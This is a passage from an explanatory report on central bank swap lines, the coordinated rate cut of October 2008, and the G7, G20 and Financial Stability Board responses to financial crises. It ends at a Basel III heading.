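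This pattern is good evidence that the lines met a need. A bank would have been unlikely to pay the extra 100 basis points and tie up collateral if it could have borrowed dollars more cheaply elsewhere. The pattern is weaker evidence of the lines' effect on the market as a whole. Dealers and bank treasurers told Goldberg and colleagues, who worked at the New York Fed, that conditions had improved for several reasons. Among them, European banks needed fewer dollars after writing down their American assets, and large American banks had become more confident about lending.

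### Before and after Lehman

Baba and Packer (2009), in *From turmoil to crisis*, tried to isolate the effect of the swap lines statistically. They extracted the common movement in the daily premiums on dollars obtained with euros, Swiss francs and pounds from August 2007 to January 2009. They estimated how this common premium changed on days when European central banks auctioned dollars, and after the Federal Reserve removed the caps on 13 October 2008. They controlled for the cost of insuring against default by European and American financial firms, and for strains in the ordinary dollar market.

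Before Lehman failed, the auctions had no detectable effect on the level of the premium, but they did seem to make it less volatile. On days when the ECB auctioned three-month dollar loans, the premium's volatility was about 92% lower. The ECB held only two such auctions before Lehman's bankruptcy, however, so there is very little evidence behind that figure.

After Lehman's collapse, auctions of loans for 28 days or longer lowered the premium itself, and removing the caps lowered it by at least 30 basis points. Baba and Packer say the effect may have been larger, because their controls could have absorbed some of it. The premium on dollars obtained with euros averaged 83 basis points over those months, so the relief was large but far from complete.

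The estimate could also be too high. Baba and Packer's method treats every day from 13 October onwards as a day with unlimited lines, so it also includes the effects of anything else that began around then. The US Treasury had guaranteed money market funds in September, and on 7 October the Federal Reserve had announced that it would buy companies' short-term debt. On 14 October, American authorities announced a guarantee for new bank debt and $250 billion of capital for banks. Baba and Packer acknowledge that the earlier measures probably helped, and that the unlimited lines may have worked better because of them.

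Nobody can observe how the autumn of 2008 would have gone without the swap lines, and simple comparisons over time can overstate or understate their effect. The Federal Reserve enlarged the lines when stress was at its worst, so some of the later improvement might have happened anyway. Banks also borrowed most when stress was worst, which can make the lending look ineffective.

Studies of the early months of the crisis reached different conclusions depending on their method. According to Goldberg and colleagues, John Taylor and John Williams found that the Federal Reserve's domestic dollar auctions did not reduce the three-month Libor-OIS spread. James McAndrews, Asani Sarkar and Zhenyu Wang studied daily changes in the spread instead of its level, and included announcements as well as auctions. They found that spreads fell, and that most of the effect of announcements came from those about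 the swap lines.

### Countries with and without a line

Another approach is to compare Brazil, Mexico, South Korea and Singapore with the emerging economies that the Federal Reserve left out in October 2008. Those economies give a rough idea of what might have happened to the four countries without their swap lines.

*Selective Swap Arrangements and the Global Financial Crisis* (Aizenman and Pasricha, 2010) found that the four countries' currencies rose by an average of about 4% the day after the announcement, while those of other emerging economies fell by 0.15%. But all four currencies later fell below their pre-announcement levels.

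The cost of insuring the four governments' debt also fell, but it fell for other emerging economies too, and for most of them the decline had begun earlier. The IMF announced its new lending facility at the same time, which may have helped the countries without a swap line. The comparison is also biased because the Federal Reserve had picked the four partly for their sound policies, so investors might have returned to them first anyway.

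*Dollar Illiquidity and Central Bank Swap Arrangements during the Global Financial Crisis* avoids part of this problem by comparing how much different countries gained when foreign central banks auctioned dollars. The cost of insuring government debt improved more in countries with closer trade or investment ties to the United States. We would expect this pattern if the auctions were relieving a dollar shortage, but it gives little indication of how large the overall benefit was.

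### Why the swap-line price acts as a ceiling

Bahaj and Reis (2021), in *Central Bank Swap Lines*, gave up on measuring the effect in 2007–2009 because they thought identifying it was "hopeless". Instead, they worked out what a swap line should do in theory and then looked for a later change that had little to do with market conditions.

A bank that can borrow dollars from its own central bank at a known rate has no reason to pay much more for them in the market. It can also lend those dollars to others, so the swap line should limit the premium for everyone. In an example with invented rates, the dollar OIS rate is 1% and the ECB lends swap-line dollars at 2%. The ECB's main policy rate is 1.5%, and it pays banks 1.25% on deposits. The market premium over the dollar OIS rate is 1.5 percentage points.

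1. A bank borrows $100 million from the ECB for a week at 2%.
2. It lends the dollars to another bank through a foreign exchange swap and receives euros, agreeing now on the rate at which they will reverse the exchange.
3. It deposits the euros at the ECB for the week.
4. After a week it takes back the euros, exchanges them for dollars at the agreed rate and repays the ECB.

The bank earns the 1% dollar rate plus the 1.5-point premium, minus 0.25 points because the ECB's deposit rate is below its policy rate. It therefore earns 2.25% and pays 2%. Its profit is $100 million × 0.25% × 7/360, or about $4,900, with almost no risk. Other banks will do the same, and the extra dollars they lend will push the premium down to 1.25 points, where the profit disappears.

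Bahaj and Reis express this limit as:

x ≤ (iˢ − i) + (p* − v*)

Here x is the premium, iˢ is the interest rate on swap-line dollars, i is the dollar OIS rate for the same period, p* is the foreign central bank's policy rate and v* is the rate it pays on deposits. In the example, the ceiling is (2 − 1) + (1.5 − 1.25) = 1.25 percentage points. When a central bank pays its full policy rate on deposits, the second bracket is zero and the ceiling equals the Federal Reserve's markup over the OIS rate. The Bank of England did this after March 2009, so the ceiling on the premium for pounds was 100 basis points.

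The argument holds only if the bank has spare collateral, capital rules do not make the trade too expensive, and the central bank is offering dollars that day.

A cheaper swap line should help even banks that never use it, because it strengthens their position when they bargain with dealers. Suppose supplying a swap costs a dealer 0.2 points and borrowing through the swap line costs a bank 1 point. A bank with as much bargaining power as the dealer pays the midpoint, 0.6. If the swap line's price falls to 0.5, the bank pays 0.35. Bahaj and Reis therefore predicted that a price cut would remove the most expensive quotes and lower the average.

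### The price cut of November 2011

On 30 November 2011, the Federal Reserve announced that it would cut its markup on swap-line dollars from 100 to 50 basis points. The change took effect on 5 December and applied to the ECB and the central banks of Britain, Canada, Japan and Switzerland.

The cut was a response to the euro area's debt crisis, so it was not random. But Bahaj and Reis argue that its timing had little to do with recent movements in the premium. FOMC transcripts show that the date depended on long negotiations with the foreign central banks, and that nobody at the meeting mentioned the one-week premium. The committee also debated a smaller cut, to 75 basis points, and press reports suggest that the announcement surprised markets.

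They compared five currencies whose central banks had swap lines with five whose lines had expired in 2010: the Australian and New Zealand dollars and the Danish, Norwegian and Swedish currencies. Anything that affected all ten should cancel out in the comparison. Their main test used about 288,000 price quotes for one-week swaps, from the week before the announcement and from 8–13 December, after banks had received the first dollars at the new price.

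The average premium fell by 0.28 percentage points relative to the currencies without swap lines. The 90th percentile, the level that only a tenth of quotes exceeded, fell by 0.59 points. The estimated fall in the median was 0.21 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The effect was strongest on the most expensive quotes, as the theory predicted.

Part of the gap arose because the premium rose for the five currencies without lines. Bahaj and Reis attribute this to a shock that hit swap dealers in general, but the estimate is right only if that shock would have affected both groups equally. When the whole of November is compared with the whole of January, the rise for currencies without lines disappears and the average effect is almost the same, but it is too uncertain to rule out zero. The ECB also announced large new loans to banks on 8 December. Leaving out the euro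 reduced the estimate to 0.21 points, but it remained statistically significant.

Quarter-ends provide a separate test that does not depend on a change of policy. From 2016 the premium jumped at the end of most quarters, when some regulators measure banks' balance sheets and dealers become reluctant to lend. The ECB and its partners then offered one-week dollars only once a week, on dates set months in advance. The premium rose above the ceiling just after banks had made their last bids before the quarter's final auction, and fell back below it when that auction's dollars arrived.

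Together these results are strong evidence that the ceiling is real. They make it more believable that unlimited lines held the premium down in October 2008, but they don't show how much higher it would have gone without the lines.

The 2011 cut in the price of swap lines also led European banks with access to them to buy more dollar corporate bonds, relative to other banks and other currencies. Bahaj and Reis count this as a benefit, because insurance against a dollar shortage encourages investment. Ding, Lewis and Zeng consider it a danger, arguing that swap lines encourage banks to rely too much on dollars, which exposes foreign economies and the market for US government bonds to greater trouble later. Some FOMC members worried about this moral hazard in 2007.

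### From expiry to permanence

The lines had been closed for just over three months when Greece's debt crisis spread through the euro area. On Sunday 9 May 2010, the FOMC met by videoconference and reopened lines with the ECB and the central banks of Britain, Canada and Switzerland. The Bank of Japan followed a day later. The FOMC could act within a weekend because the contracts were essentially already written.

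Banks borrowed little this time. Bahaj and Reis could not detect an effect on the premium, which was already well below the ceiling. European governments were also agreeing on a rescue fund that weekend, so any improvement would have been hard to attribute to the swap lines.

The FOMC extended the lines several times, and in October 2013 the six central banks made them permanent. The lines have no announced limits and run in both directions, although the Federal Reserve has never used them to borrow foreign currency. As standing arrangements, they are legally and practically ready before a crisis, but the Federal Reserve still approves each drawing, and changing the price or the schedule requires an agreement among the central banks. The negotiations before the 2011 price cut show that reaching an agreement can take time even among partners who know each other well.

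### March 2020 and March 2023

The permanent lines faced their first severe test in March 2020, when investors and companies rushed to hold dollars during the COVID-19 pandemic. The six central banks changed the terms of those lines, and the Federal Reserve reopened lines with nine other countries.

| Date in March 2020 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Sunday 15 | The six central banks cut the markup from 50 to 25 basis points and added weekly loans of 84 days |
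| Thursday 19 | The Federal Reserve opened temporary lines of $60 billion each for Australia, Brazil, Mexico, Singapore, South Korea and Sweden, and $30 billion each for Denmark, New Zealand and Norway |
| Friday 20 | The six central banks announced that one-week loans would be available daily, from Monday 23 March |
| Tuesday 24 | Japanese banks borrowed $89 billion, compared with a one-day record of $50 billion in the 2008 crisis |
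| Friday 27 | Total lending reached 43% of its 2008 peak, or about $250 billion |
| Tuesday 31 | The Federal Reserve announced a facility that would lend dollars to other foreign central banks against their US government bonds |

Lending peaked at $449 billion, according to The Standard's *European officials consider pooling dollars to lessen Fed reliance after Trump shocks*. The facility announced on 31 March resembled the loans Jeffrey Lacker suggested for the four emerging economies in October 2008.

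In the 2008 crisis, ten months passed between the announcement of the first $24 billion of swap lines and the removal of the caps. In 2020, the ECB and four other central banks had lines without announced limits from the start, and the main changes to their terms took five days. Banks could borrow at the new rate that same week.

The permanent lines explain only part of the difference. The 2007 crisis developed slowly, and officials did not know how many dollars foreign banks needed, while the danger in March 2020 was obvious. By then, the Federal Reserve also no longer faced the balance-sheet limits that had restricted the lines until October 2008.

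In March 2020, the Federal Reserve announced the nine temporary lines only four days after it changed the terms of the permanent ones. They went to the same nine central banks that had received lines in 2008 and lost them in 2010, so a previous agreement apparently allowed a decision almost as quickly as a permanent one. Delivering the money took longer. The Bank of Korea held its first auction on 31 March, twelve days after the announcement, though it had needed about five weeks in 2008.

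The delay matters because the dollars themselves seem to have helped more than the announcements. Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, cites research on early 2020 which found that funding strains eased more when banks received the dollars than when central banks announced the facilities. It also cites evidence that dollars became cheaper in the swap market for countries with access to the Federal Reserve's lending, at first only for those with swap lines. The benefit was mostly emergency relief. *The Fed's International Dollar Liquidity Facilities* reports that access left longer-term patterns of cross-border capital flows broadly unchanged.

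The central banks acted even faster in March 2023, after bank failures in the United States. On Sunday 19 March, the day Swiss authorities arranged the rescue of Credit Suisse, the six central banks announced that they would again offer one-week dollar loans every day instead of once a week. The daily auctions began on Monday and went back to weekly in May. Banks borrowed very little, so the episode is evidence of how quickly a standing arrangement can be adjusted, but not of how much the adjustment helped.

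### Would Washington keep the lines open?

All of this depends on the Federal Reserve's willingness to lend, which allies began to question in 2025. That March, six people told Reuters that European central bankers and supervisors had informally discussed whether they could still rely on the Federal Reserve for dollars (*Some European officials weigh if they can rely on Fed for dollars*). Their trust in the US government had weakened after President Trump imposed tariffs on allies and seemed to endorse Russia's position on Ukraine. They considered what would happen if the government pressed the Federal Reserve to suspend the lines, and some looked for alternatives.

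The officials thought a suspension was highly unlikely, and the Federal Reserve had given no sign of planning one. Closing the lines would also hurt the United States, because foreign banks short of dollars would sell American assets. Deutsche Bank analysts cited in BNN Bloomberg's *US Fed backstop fears could threaten US dollar, Deutsche Bank says* (2025) thought that withdrawing the lines would be the greatest threat to the dollar's status as a reserve currency since the Second World War.

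European authorities prepared anyway. By May 2025, ECB supervisors were pressing banks about their need for dollars, according to the Cyprus Mail's *ECB supervisors press banks on dollar funding over Trump concerns, sources say* (2025). Klaas Knot, then head of the Dutch central bank, brought up Europe's reliance on the swap lines at a meeting of the ECB's Governing Council, The Standard reported. Officials also considered pooling dollars that central banks already held. In public, however, ECB vice-president Luis de Guindos said the ECB remained confident in the Federal Reserve, according to a June column that CFO India (2025) reposted.

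The same column also raised the possibility that Trump might demand concessions over Greenland before Denmark could have a swap line. Denmark is a plausible example because it received temporary lines in 2008 and 2020 but has no permanent one. In October 2025 the US Treasury opened a $20 billion swap line for Argentina, whose president was a political ally of Trump. The money came from the Treasury's own fund, not the Federal Reserve, but the swap line showed that the administration was willing to use dollar loans to support its friends.

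By 2026 the question had become how much say the administration should have over the Federal Reserve's lending abroad. Bove (2026), in *Dollar swaps were once emergency lifelines for foreign powers*, reports that Kevin Warsh, Trump's choice to lead the Federal Reserve, told a Senate hearing in April that Fed officials were not owed the same deference in international finance as in monetary policy. Researchers at the Peterson Institute, a Washington think tank, warned that using swaps for political ends could damage the dollar's standing.

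On 31 July the Treasury bought yen alongside Japan's finance ministry to support the currency. Two days later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called on the Federal Reserve to raise the $60 billion limit on what each foreign authority could borrow through the facility created in March 2020. Japan then said it planned to use the facility to pay for further intervention. *The FIMA Cap and the Fed's Balance Sheet* (Money, Banking and Financial Markets, 2026) objected that a higher limit would give a foreign government short-term control over the size of the Federal Reserve's balance sheet. The pressure in this case was to lend more, but it raised the same question of who decides on such lending.

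The permanent lines were still in place in the autumn of 2026, and *The Federal Reserve as the World's Unofficial Central Bank* (Wang, 2026) describes all five as standing arrangements. No dollar shortage since 2025 has been severe enough to show whether the Federal Reserve would lend freely to allies against the wishes of an American president. In November 2026 the ECB said it would review its own swap lines over the coming months, and an official acknowledged the link between such lines and wider international use of the euro (Koroes, 2026, *ECB to review swap line framework over coming months*). Those lines supply euros, so they could reduce Europe's dependence on the Federal Reserve only if banks and companies needed fewer dollars.

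## How did six central banks agree on a joint rate cut in four days?

As the swap lines grew in the autumn of 2008, some of the same central banks also cut interest rates together. The Federal Reserve, the ECB and the central banks of Britain, Canada, Sweden and Switzerland announced the cuts in a joint statement at 7 a.m. New York time on Wednesday 8 October. Fed chairman Ben Bernanke had raised the idea with two counterparts the Saturday before.

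A central bank's policy rate is the short-term interest rate it sets, and it influences what banks charge companies and households for loans. A joint cut is in some ways easier to arrange than a swap line, because no money passes between the central banks and none of them takes on a debt. But they all have to want lower rates at the same time, and the ECB didn't want them until early October.

### How the ECB came round

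The ECB tries to keep inflation below 2%. In July 2008 it raised its policy rate to 4.25%, although the Federal Reserve had already cut its own to 2%. In mid-September ECB president Jean-Claude Trichet was still calling the euro area's weakness a temporary "trough".

He became less confident once European banks such as Fortis needed government help. On Thursday 2 October the Governing Council, which sets the ECB's rates, left them unchanged. But Trichet and Papademos (2008), the ECB's president and vice-president, told reporters that the council had "discussed extensively" how the turmoil might affect growth and inflation. Trichet added that the council had begun to consider a cut and hinted that it might not wait for its next meeting on 6 November.

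Bernanke thought the ECB was "the real key". He told colleagues that it had been slow to accept that Europe would suffer along with the United States, and that a joint move would help it out of a corner. Presumably he meant that the ECB would find it awkward to cut rates alone days after deciding not to, and that a worldwide action would give it a reason to reverse that decision.

Four days was only the time it took to arrange the cut. The ECB had already spent weeks coming round to the idea, and Trichet had signalled the change in public before Bernanke called him.

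### From Saturday to Wednesday

Bloomberg's Scott Lanman reconstructed the calls in a report on 9 October, though he did not name his sources for them. On Friday 3 October Congress passed the $700 billion rescue fund, but share prices around the world kept falling. The next day Bernanke called Trichet and Mervyn King, the governor of the Bank of England. The three spoke many times over the weekend and on Monday, and each concluded that a cut would be useful.

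The central bankers knew each other well enough to talk informally. According to *Bankers' Trust*, Aditi Sahasrabuddhe's history of central bank cooperation, Bernanke and King had shared an office suite at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1980s, and King had met Trichet at Cambridge decades earlier. They still disagreed about what had caused the crisis and how to handle it, but they had been in constant contact while working on the swap lines. Former Fed governor Laurence Meyer told Lanman that this contact made a joint cut less difficult than it might seem.

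At 6 a.m. in New York (7 p.m. in Tokyo) on Tuesday 7 October, Masaaki Shirakawa of the Bank of Japan and Mark Carney of the Bank of Canada joined the other three on a conference call. The five governors worked on changes to a joint statement that the Federal Reserve had drafted. The Bank of Japan's *Statement on Monetary Policy* (2008), dated the same day, announced a unanimous vote to keep its rate at around 0.5%. A half-point cut would have taken that rate to zero, which probably helps explain why Japan supported the other banks' cuts without making one itself.

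Later that day Bernanke gave a speech suggesting that American rates might have to fall. The Dow Jones index closed 5.1% lower, its fifth daily loss in a row. At 5:30 p.m. the FOMC met by video, three weeks before its next scheduled meeting. After the staff briefings, Bernanke skipped the usual discussion of regional economies and went straight to the proposal.

The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Bernanke's statements on Oct. 7, 2008 are really pretty remarkable* (2014) reproduces Bernanke's argument from the transcript. He began with the American economy. Commodity prices had dropped, and bond prices implied that investors expected inflation of only about 1.35% a year over the next decade. His staff forecast unemployment above 7% for a couple of years. These were ordinary reasons to cut, but Bernanke admitted that he might not yet have brought the proposal to the committee without the chance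 to move jointly.

He expected the joint action to have a "multiplier effect". It would show that the central banks agreed about the danger, at a time when European governments were responding separately. It would also reduce the risk to the dollar. When a country cuts its rate alone, its currency often falls because investors can earn more elsewhere. If its main partners cut too, the difference in rates hardly changes. The newspaper lists Robert Rasche, who represented the St. Louis Fed, among those who doubted the plan. Rasche had no vote, and all ten voting members approved it.

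The FOMC had agreed to act before all of its partners had voted. In London, King called the Monetary Policy Committee together on Wednesday morning. According to the Bank of England's *Minutes of the Special Monetary Policy Committee Meeting 8 October 2008* (2008), the session replaced a regular meeting due later that day, so the members had already received most of their briefings. They voted unanimously to cut.

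Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, had even less time. *Separate minutes of the Executive Board meeting on 8 October 2008* (2008) shows that the Riksbank's chairman, Stefan Ingves, told the board that other central banks would announce half-point cuts at 1 p.m. Swedish time and had asked the Riksbank to take part. The members agreed to decide "without extensive discussion". The Riksbank was auctioning six-month loans that day, so the board lowered the interest on them by half a point and let successful bidders withdraw. Bernanke had spoken of five partners the evening before, so he was apparently counting on Sweden before its board had met.

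The ECB's Governing Council decided by teleconference. The central banks published the joint statement at 7 a.m. in New York (noon in London and 1 p.m. in Frankfurt and Stockholm), 25 hours after the five governors began their conference call. The Federal Reserve's *FOMC statement* (2008) shows the format, with three shared paragraphs followed by the bank's own decision and its reasons.

| Central bank | Change in its policy rate | When it would otherwise have decided, or how it decided |
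|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Down 0.5 points to 1.5% | Next scheduled meeting on 28–29 October |
| ECB | Down 0.5 points to 3.75% | Next scheduled meeting on 6 November |
| Bank of England | Down 0.5 points to 4.5% | Regular meeting due to begin later that day |
| Bank of Canada | Down 0.5 points | Next scheduled announcement on 21 October |
| Riksbank | Down 0.5 points to 4.25% | Board meeting called for the joint action |
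| Swiss National Bank | Target range down 0.25 points to 2–3% | Last regular assessment on 18 September |
| Bank of Japan | None | Had voted on 7 October to stay at about 0.5% |
| People's Bank of China | Down 0.27 points | Separate decision later the same day |

The Swiss National Bank lowered its target range for interest rates by only a quarter of a point, although news reports often describe all six banks as cutting by half a point. Its *Joint statement by central banks* (2008) explains that the bank steered a market rate, three-month Libor for Swiss francs, within this range. Libor had been at 3%, near the top of the old range, and the bank now aimed for 2.5%, the middle of the new one, so it could describe the step as an easing of 50 basis points.

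DW's *Coordinated Rate Cut* (2008) and other news reports counted China as a participant. But the joint statement does not mention China, and ThinkAdvisor's *Seven major central banks cut interest rates* (2008) places China's cut later in the day. Hong Kong lowered its rates by a full point. *Bank of Canada cuts interest rates*, a notice from the Canadian Real Estate Association (CREA), describes the Chinese and Hong Kong cuts as outside the official joint action.

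### Why each central bank voted separately

The governors could agree on a plan by telephone, but each central bank had to set its own interest rate, and most governors could not do that without a committee. In Britain, a 1998 law gives the decision to the Monetary Policy Committee. King could call a special meeting under that law but could not commit the members to a result. At the Federal Reserve, the FOMC set the target for the overnight rate, and the Board of Governors separately approved the Boston Fed's request for a matching cut in the rate on the Fed's direct loans to banks.

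Each committee also had to justify the cut under its own mandate. This was hardest in Britain, where inflation was 4.7% against a target of 2% and the committee expected it to pass 5%. The committee argued that inflation would then fall back as the economy weakened, and that the risks had "shifted decisively to the downside". The European Central Bank's *Monetary policy decisions* (2008) similarly argued that the risk of higher inflation had recently decreased. The Swedish board accepted that conditions in Sweden differed somewhat from those abroad but still thought a cut was right.

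The British politician John Redwood objected in the *Reading Evening Post* that the statement he heard in Parliament justified the cut as part of a worldwide action and did not mention the inflation target. He supported the decision but had long doubted that a central bank in a democracy could be truly independent. The committee's minutes, published two weeks later, make the case on inflation at length but also include "a strong argument" for joining the international action, so he was right that coordination was a factor in the decision.

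None of the six central banks needed its government's consent to cut rates. Britain's government knew about the cut in advance, although the central banks are sometimes said not to have told their governments. Dave Ramsden, a finance ministry official, attended the special meeting of the Bank of England's rate-setting committee, where the ministry's representative can speak but not vote. Prime Minister Gordon Brown announced the cut in Parliament a little after noon, just as the central banks were publishing it. In Sweden, the vice chairman of the Riksbank's General Council, a supervisory body chosen by parliament, attended the Riksbank's meeting. It is unclear from the published records whether Bernanke told the US Treasury or Trichet told any euro-area government.

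### What happened to markets

Share prices in Europe jumped on the news but soon fell back. The main Swiss index rose 1.58% after the announcement and then closed 5.51% down, according to Swissinfo's *Central bank joins interest rates cuts*. American shares opened lower. *Coordinated rate cuts unprecedented* (Henn, 2008) reports that the Dow fell 200 points before lunch, recovered at 1 p.m. for no obvious reason and dropped sharply again just before the close. David Wyss, chief economist at the rating agency Standard & Poor's, told Henn that "everybody is just plain scared".

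Share prices might have fallen further without the cut, so one bad day doesn't prove that it failed. According to the Federal Reserve's minutes for late October, investors responded to the cut by lowering their forecasts of American interest rates, which is one of the ways a rate cut is supposed to work.

However, a lower policy rate could do little to ease banks' fear of lending to one another. Three-month dollar Libor stood almost 300 basis points above comparable risk-free rates, according to the Bank of England. Even if lenders passed it on in full, a cut of 50 basis points would offset only about a sixth of that gap. Swap lines, guarantees and new capital addressed banks' fear more directly.

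The officials who made the cut knew this. Bernanke told the FOMC that he did not think monetary policy would solve the problem and that he wanted a "bridge" until governments acted. The Bank of England's committee said much the same and welcomed the government's plan, announced that morning, to put capital into the largest British banks. The cost of insuring banks' debt fell immediately after that announcement. When money markets improved a little later in October, the Federal Reserve's minutes linked the improvement to government guarantees, the swap lines and new lending programmes, and did not mention the rate cut.

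The FOMC cut by another half-point, to 1%, on 29 October. Two days later Japan made its first cut in seven years. The decision was close and the cut was smaller than many had expected, according to RNZ's *Japan makes rare interest rate cut to stem crisis* (2008). On 14 November Bernanke acknowledged in *Policy Coordination Among Central Banks* (2008) that monetary policy had not ended the strains.

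### Did coordination add anything?

*Bankers' Trust* calls the joint cut the first of its kind and judges that it had "at best a modest effect" in calming markets. Ted Truman, a former Fed economist, was more hopeful on the day. He told Henn that the authorities needed "overwhelming force", and he saw the cut as a promise to keep creating money until banks started lending it. Market prices cannot show how much the cut helped, because the British bank rescue came on the same morning.

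The effect on timing is easier to see. The ECB acted four weeks before its next scheduled meeting, and Bernanke's account suggests the Federal Reserve might otherwise have waited too. In Britain the joint action made almost no difference, because investors already expected a half-point cut at the regular meeting that week.

Central banks coordinated more loosely after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Federal Reserve cut its rate by half a point, and the ECB and the central banks of Canada, Switzerland and Sweden followed. They had been in touch beforehand, and Alan Greenspan, then the Fed's chairman, told the FOMC that the foreign central bankers he had spoken to were "acutely sensitive" to what it was about to do. But they did not issue a joint statement, and the other banks could see the Fed's cut before making their own decisions.

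Having one bank cut first and waiting for others to follow is easier to organise, because a slow committee doesn't delay anyone else. With the joint cut in 2008, if the British committee had voted no on Wednesday morning, the other banks would have had to rewrite their statement within hours. But waiting for others to follow had not worked during this crisis. The Federal Reserve had been cutting its rate since September 2007, while the ECB had raised rates in response to its own inflation problem.

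## How fast were the G20 and the Financial Stability Board?

Bernanke had hoped the joint rate cut would be a bridge until governments acted. Finance ministers agreed on emergency measures within days, but presidents and prime ministers needed months to arrange summits, and regulators spent years changing the rules for banks.

### The G7 plan and the bank rescues

The G7's finance ministers and central bank governors met in Washington on Friday 10 October 2008, two days after the rate cut. Most of them had to be there anyway for the annual meetings of the IMF and the World Bank. They issued a one-page plan that day (G7, 2008). They promised to prevent the failure of banks important to the whole financial system and to get money markets working again. They also promised to make sure that banks could raise capital "from public as well as private sources", keep deposit insurance strong, and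 help restart the market for mortgage securities where appropriate.

The plan contained no amounts or dates and left each country to decide what to do. DW's *Tackling the Credit Crunch* (2008) described the details as sketchy. US Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson called the plan a "coherent framework" for the countries' individual and collective steps (*Statement by Secretary Henry M. Paulson, Jr*). On Saturday the IMF's policy committee, which represents many more countries, endorsed it. According to the IMF's *World Finance Chiefs Back Action Plan to Combat Crisis* (2008), managing director Dominique Strauss-Kahn called this the "first big success in coordination".

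Governments committed the money over the next three days. On Sunday the leaders of the euro countries met in Paris and agreed to guarantee new bank debt and to put capital into banks that needed it. Under a guarantee, the government repays lenders if the bank cannot, so lenders no longer have to worry about what the bank owns. New capital gives the bank more of its own money to absorb losses. On Monday Germany and France announced national packages, and Britain said it would put £37 billion into three large banks. On Tuesday the United States announced its own guarantee and $250 billion of capital. By Friday 17 October, a week after the G7 meeting, Germany's parliament had passed the law needed for its package.

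It is hard to say how much of this the G7 plan caused. Britain had announced its rescue plan two days before the ministers met, and Congress had already given the US Treasury $700 billion. The G7 plan probably did more to persuade other governments to adopt the same approach in the same week. They could move quickly because each was rescuing its own banks with its own money, so nobody had to negotiate contributions to a common fund.

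### How the G20 became a leaders' forum

On 22 October the US government announced that it would host a summit of G20 leaders in Washington on 14–15 November. The G20's finance ministers and central bank governors had been meeting since 1999 without much influence, but the G7 countries now wanted the cooperation of members such as China. The G20's members produced about 90% of the world's income, according to *The Status Quo Crisis*, a history of the financial reforms by the political economist Eric Helleiner (2014).

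French President Nicolas Sarkozy and British Prime Minister Gordon Brown had both compared the task to the Bretton Woods conference of 1944, which designed the post-war monetary system. But with just over three weeks to prepare, the leaders could do little more than agree on principles and assign work. The G20's *Declaration of the Summit on Financial Markets and the World Economy* (2008) came with a 47-item action plan, mostly about financial regulation. Insurance Journal's *Main Points from G20 Leaders Summit Communique* (2008) reported that the leaders told their finance ministers to work out specifics by 31 March 2009, in time for the next summit.

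The deadline helped because a date for the next summit gave officials a reason to finish and let leaders ask why something was late. When the leaders met again in London on 2 April 2009, they published a progress report on all 47 items, according to the G20's *Declaration on Strengthening the Financial System* (2009). But they could not punish a government that fell behind. In Washington they had also promised to avoid new trade barriers for twelve months, and seventeen G20 members broke that promise within six months.

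The leaders also called for government spending and tax cuts to support demand, but only "as appropriate". Helleiner doubts that this call changed much, because voters and businesses at home were already demanding help. China had announced a programme worth about $586 billion five days before the Washington summit. Alistair Darling, then Britain's finance minister, later wrote that British officials hoped a joint effort would make their own programme more effective, but his account implies that they would have gone ahead without one.

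### What was in the $1.1 trillion?

The London summit's best-known promise was a $1.1 trillion programme for the world economy. Brown, who hosted the summit, later called this the biggest economic support programme governments had ever agreed on. Helleiner broke the total into its parts and checked what became of most of them.

| Pledge | Amount | What it amounted to |
|---|---|---|
| More resources for the IMF | $500 billion | Tripled the IMF's lending capacity to $750 billion, though the original $250 billion would have covered its crisis lending up to August 2009 |
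| New Special Drawing Rights | $250 billion | Issued in August 2009, with about $100 billion going to developing and emerging economies |
| Support for trade finance over two years | At least $250 billion | Mostly existing export aid, according to critics |
| Lending by development banks | At least $100 billion | Additional loans to low-income countries |

Special Drawing Rights are a reserve asset that the IMF creates and distributes to its members. A government can exchange them with other governments for dollars or another major currency. The allocation was the first in almost three decades, but the IMF distributed most of it to rich countries that did not need it. South Korea received the equivalent of $3.4 billion. It already had a $30 billion swap line with the Federal Reserve and had drawn as much as $16.3 billion from it.

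The $500 billion for the IMF was a promise to lend to the Fund if it needed more money. Many governments enlarged their existing credit lines to the Fund, and China, Russia and Brazil bought bonds from it. But countries borrowed much less than the leaders had prepared for. From September 2008 to August 2009, the IMF committed just under $167 billion in its main crisis programmes, and borrowers drew about $43 billion of that. Nearly half of the committed money was in precautionary credit lines for Mexico, Poland and Colombia, which drew nothing.

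G20 officials had acknowledged before the summit that the IMF could meet the demand they expected, but they wanted extra money in case the crisis got worse, a sensible precaution in early 2009. Helleiner accepts that the large numbers may have improved confidence, though nobody can measure by how much. The trillion-dollar programme is therefore better understood as insurance than as spending.

### How the Forum became the Board

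The Financial Stability Forum still had no seats for China, India or Brazil when the G20 leaders met in Washington and called on it to admit more members. In London they replaced it with the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which began work at once.

The FSB took in every G20 country, kept the Forum's existing members, and added Spain and the European Commission. Finance ministries, central banks and regulators represent their countries, and the IMF, the World Bank and the committees that write international financial standards also have seats. A plenary of all members decides by consensus. The BIS's *Financial Stability Forum re-established as the Financial Stability Board* (2009) also lists a chair and a steering committee, which guides the work between plenary meetings. A small secretariat at the BIS in Basel supports them.

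The FSB worked for almost six months before G20 leaders endorsed its charter at their third summit, in Pittsburgh, on 25 September 2009 (Financial Stability Board, 2009). It had no legal personality until 28 January 2013, when its members set it up as an association under Swiss law. According to the Financial Stability Board (2013), this change followed recommendations that G20 leaders had endorsed at Los Cabos, Mexico, in June 2012, and gave it more control over its finances. The FSB could act without legal personality. In November 2011, for example, it named the global banks that would have to hold extra capital.

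Timothy Geithner, by then US Treasury secretary, suggested that the FSB could become a "fourth pillar" of the world economy beside the IMF, the World Bank and the World Trade Organization. Those three bodies rest on treaties, and the first two also have large sums to lend, but the FSB has neither. Helleiner stresses in *Legacies of the 2008 Crisis for Global Financial Governance* (2016) that its members took on no legal obligations. The FSB can issue recommendations but cannot force a country to adopt them.

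The FSB's main tool is peer review. Officials from other member countries examine how well a country has implemented an agreed standard, the members discuss the findings, and the FSB publishes them with recommendations. A government that ignores the recommendations risks only embarrassment and perhaps the distrust of foreign regulators. The Risk.net report *G-20 creates Financial Stability Board from FSF* noted that the London statement did not mention even a "comply or explain" power, which would have obliged a country to give reasons for departing from a standard. A year later, *What Role for the New Financial Stability Board?* (Helleiner, 2010) listed compliance among the new body's most serious problems.

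### Basel III, from 2010 to 2026

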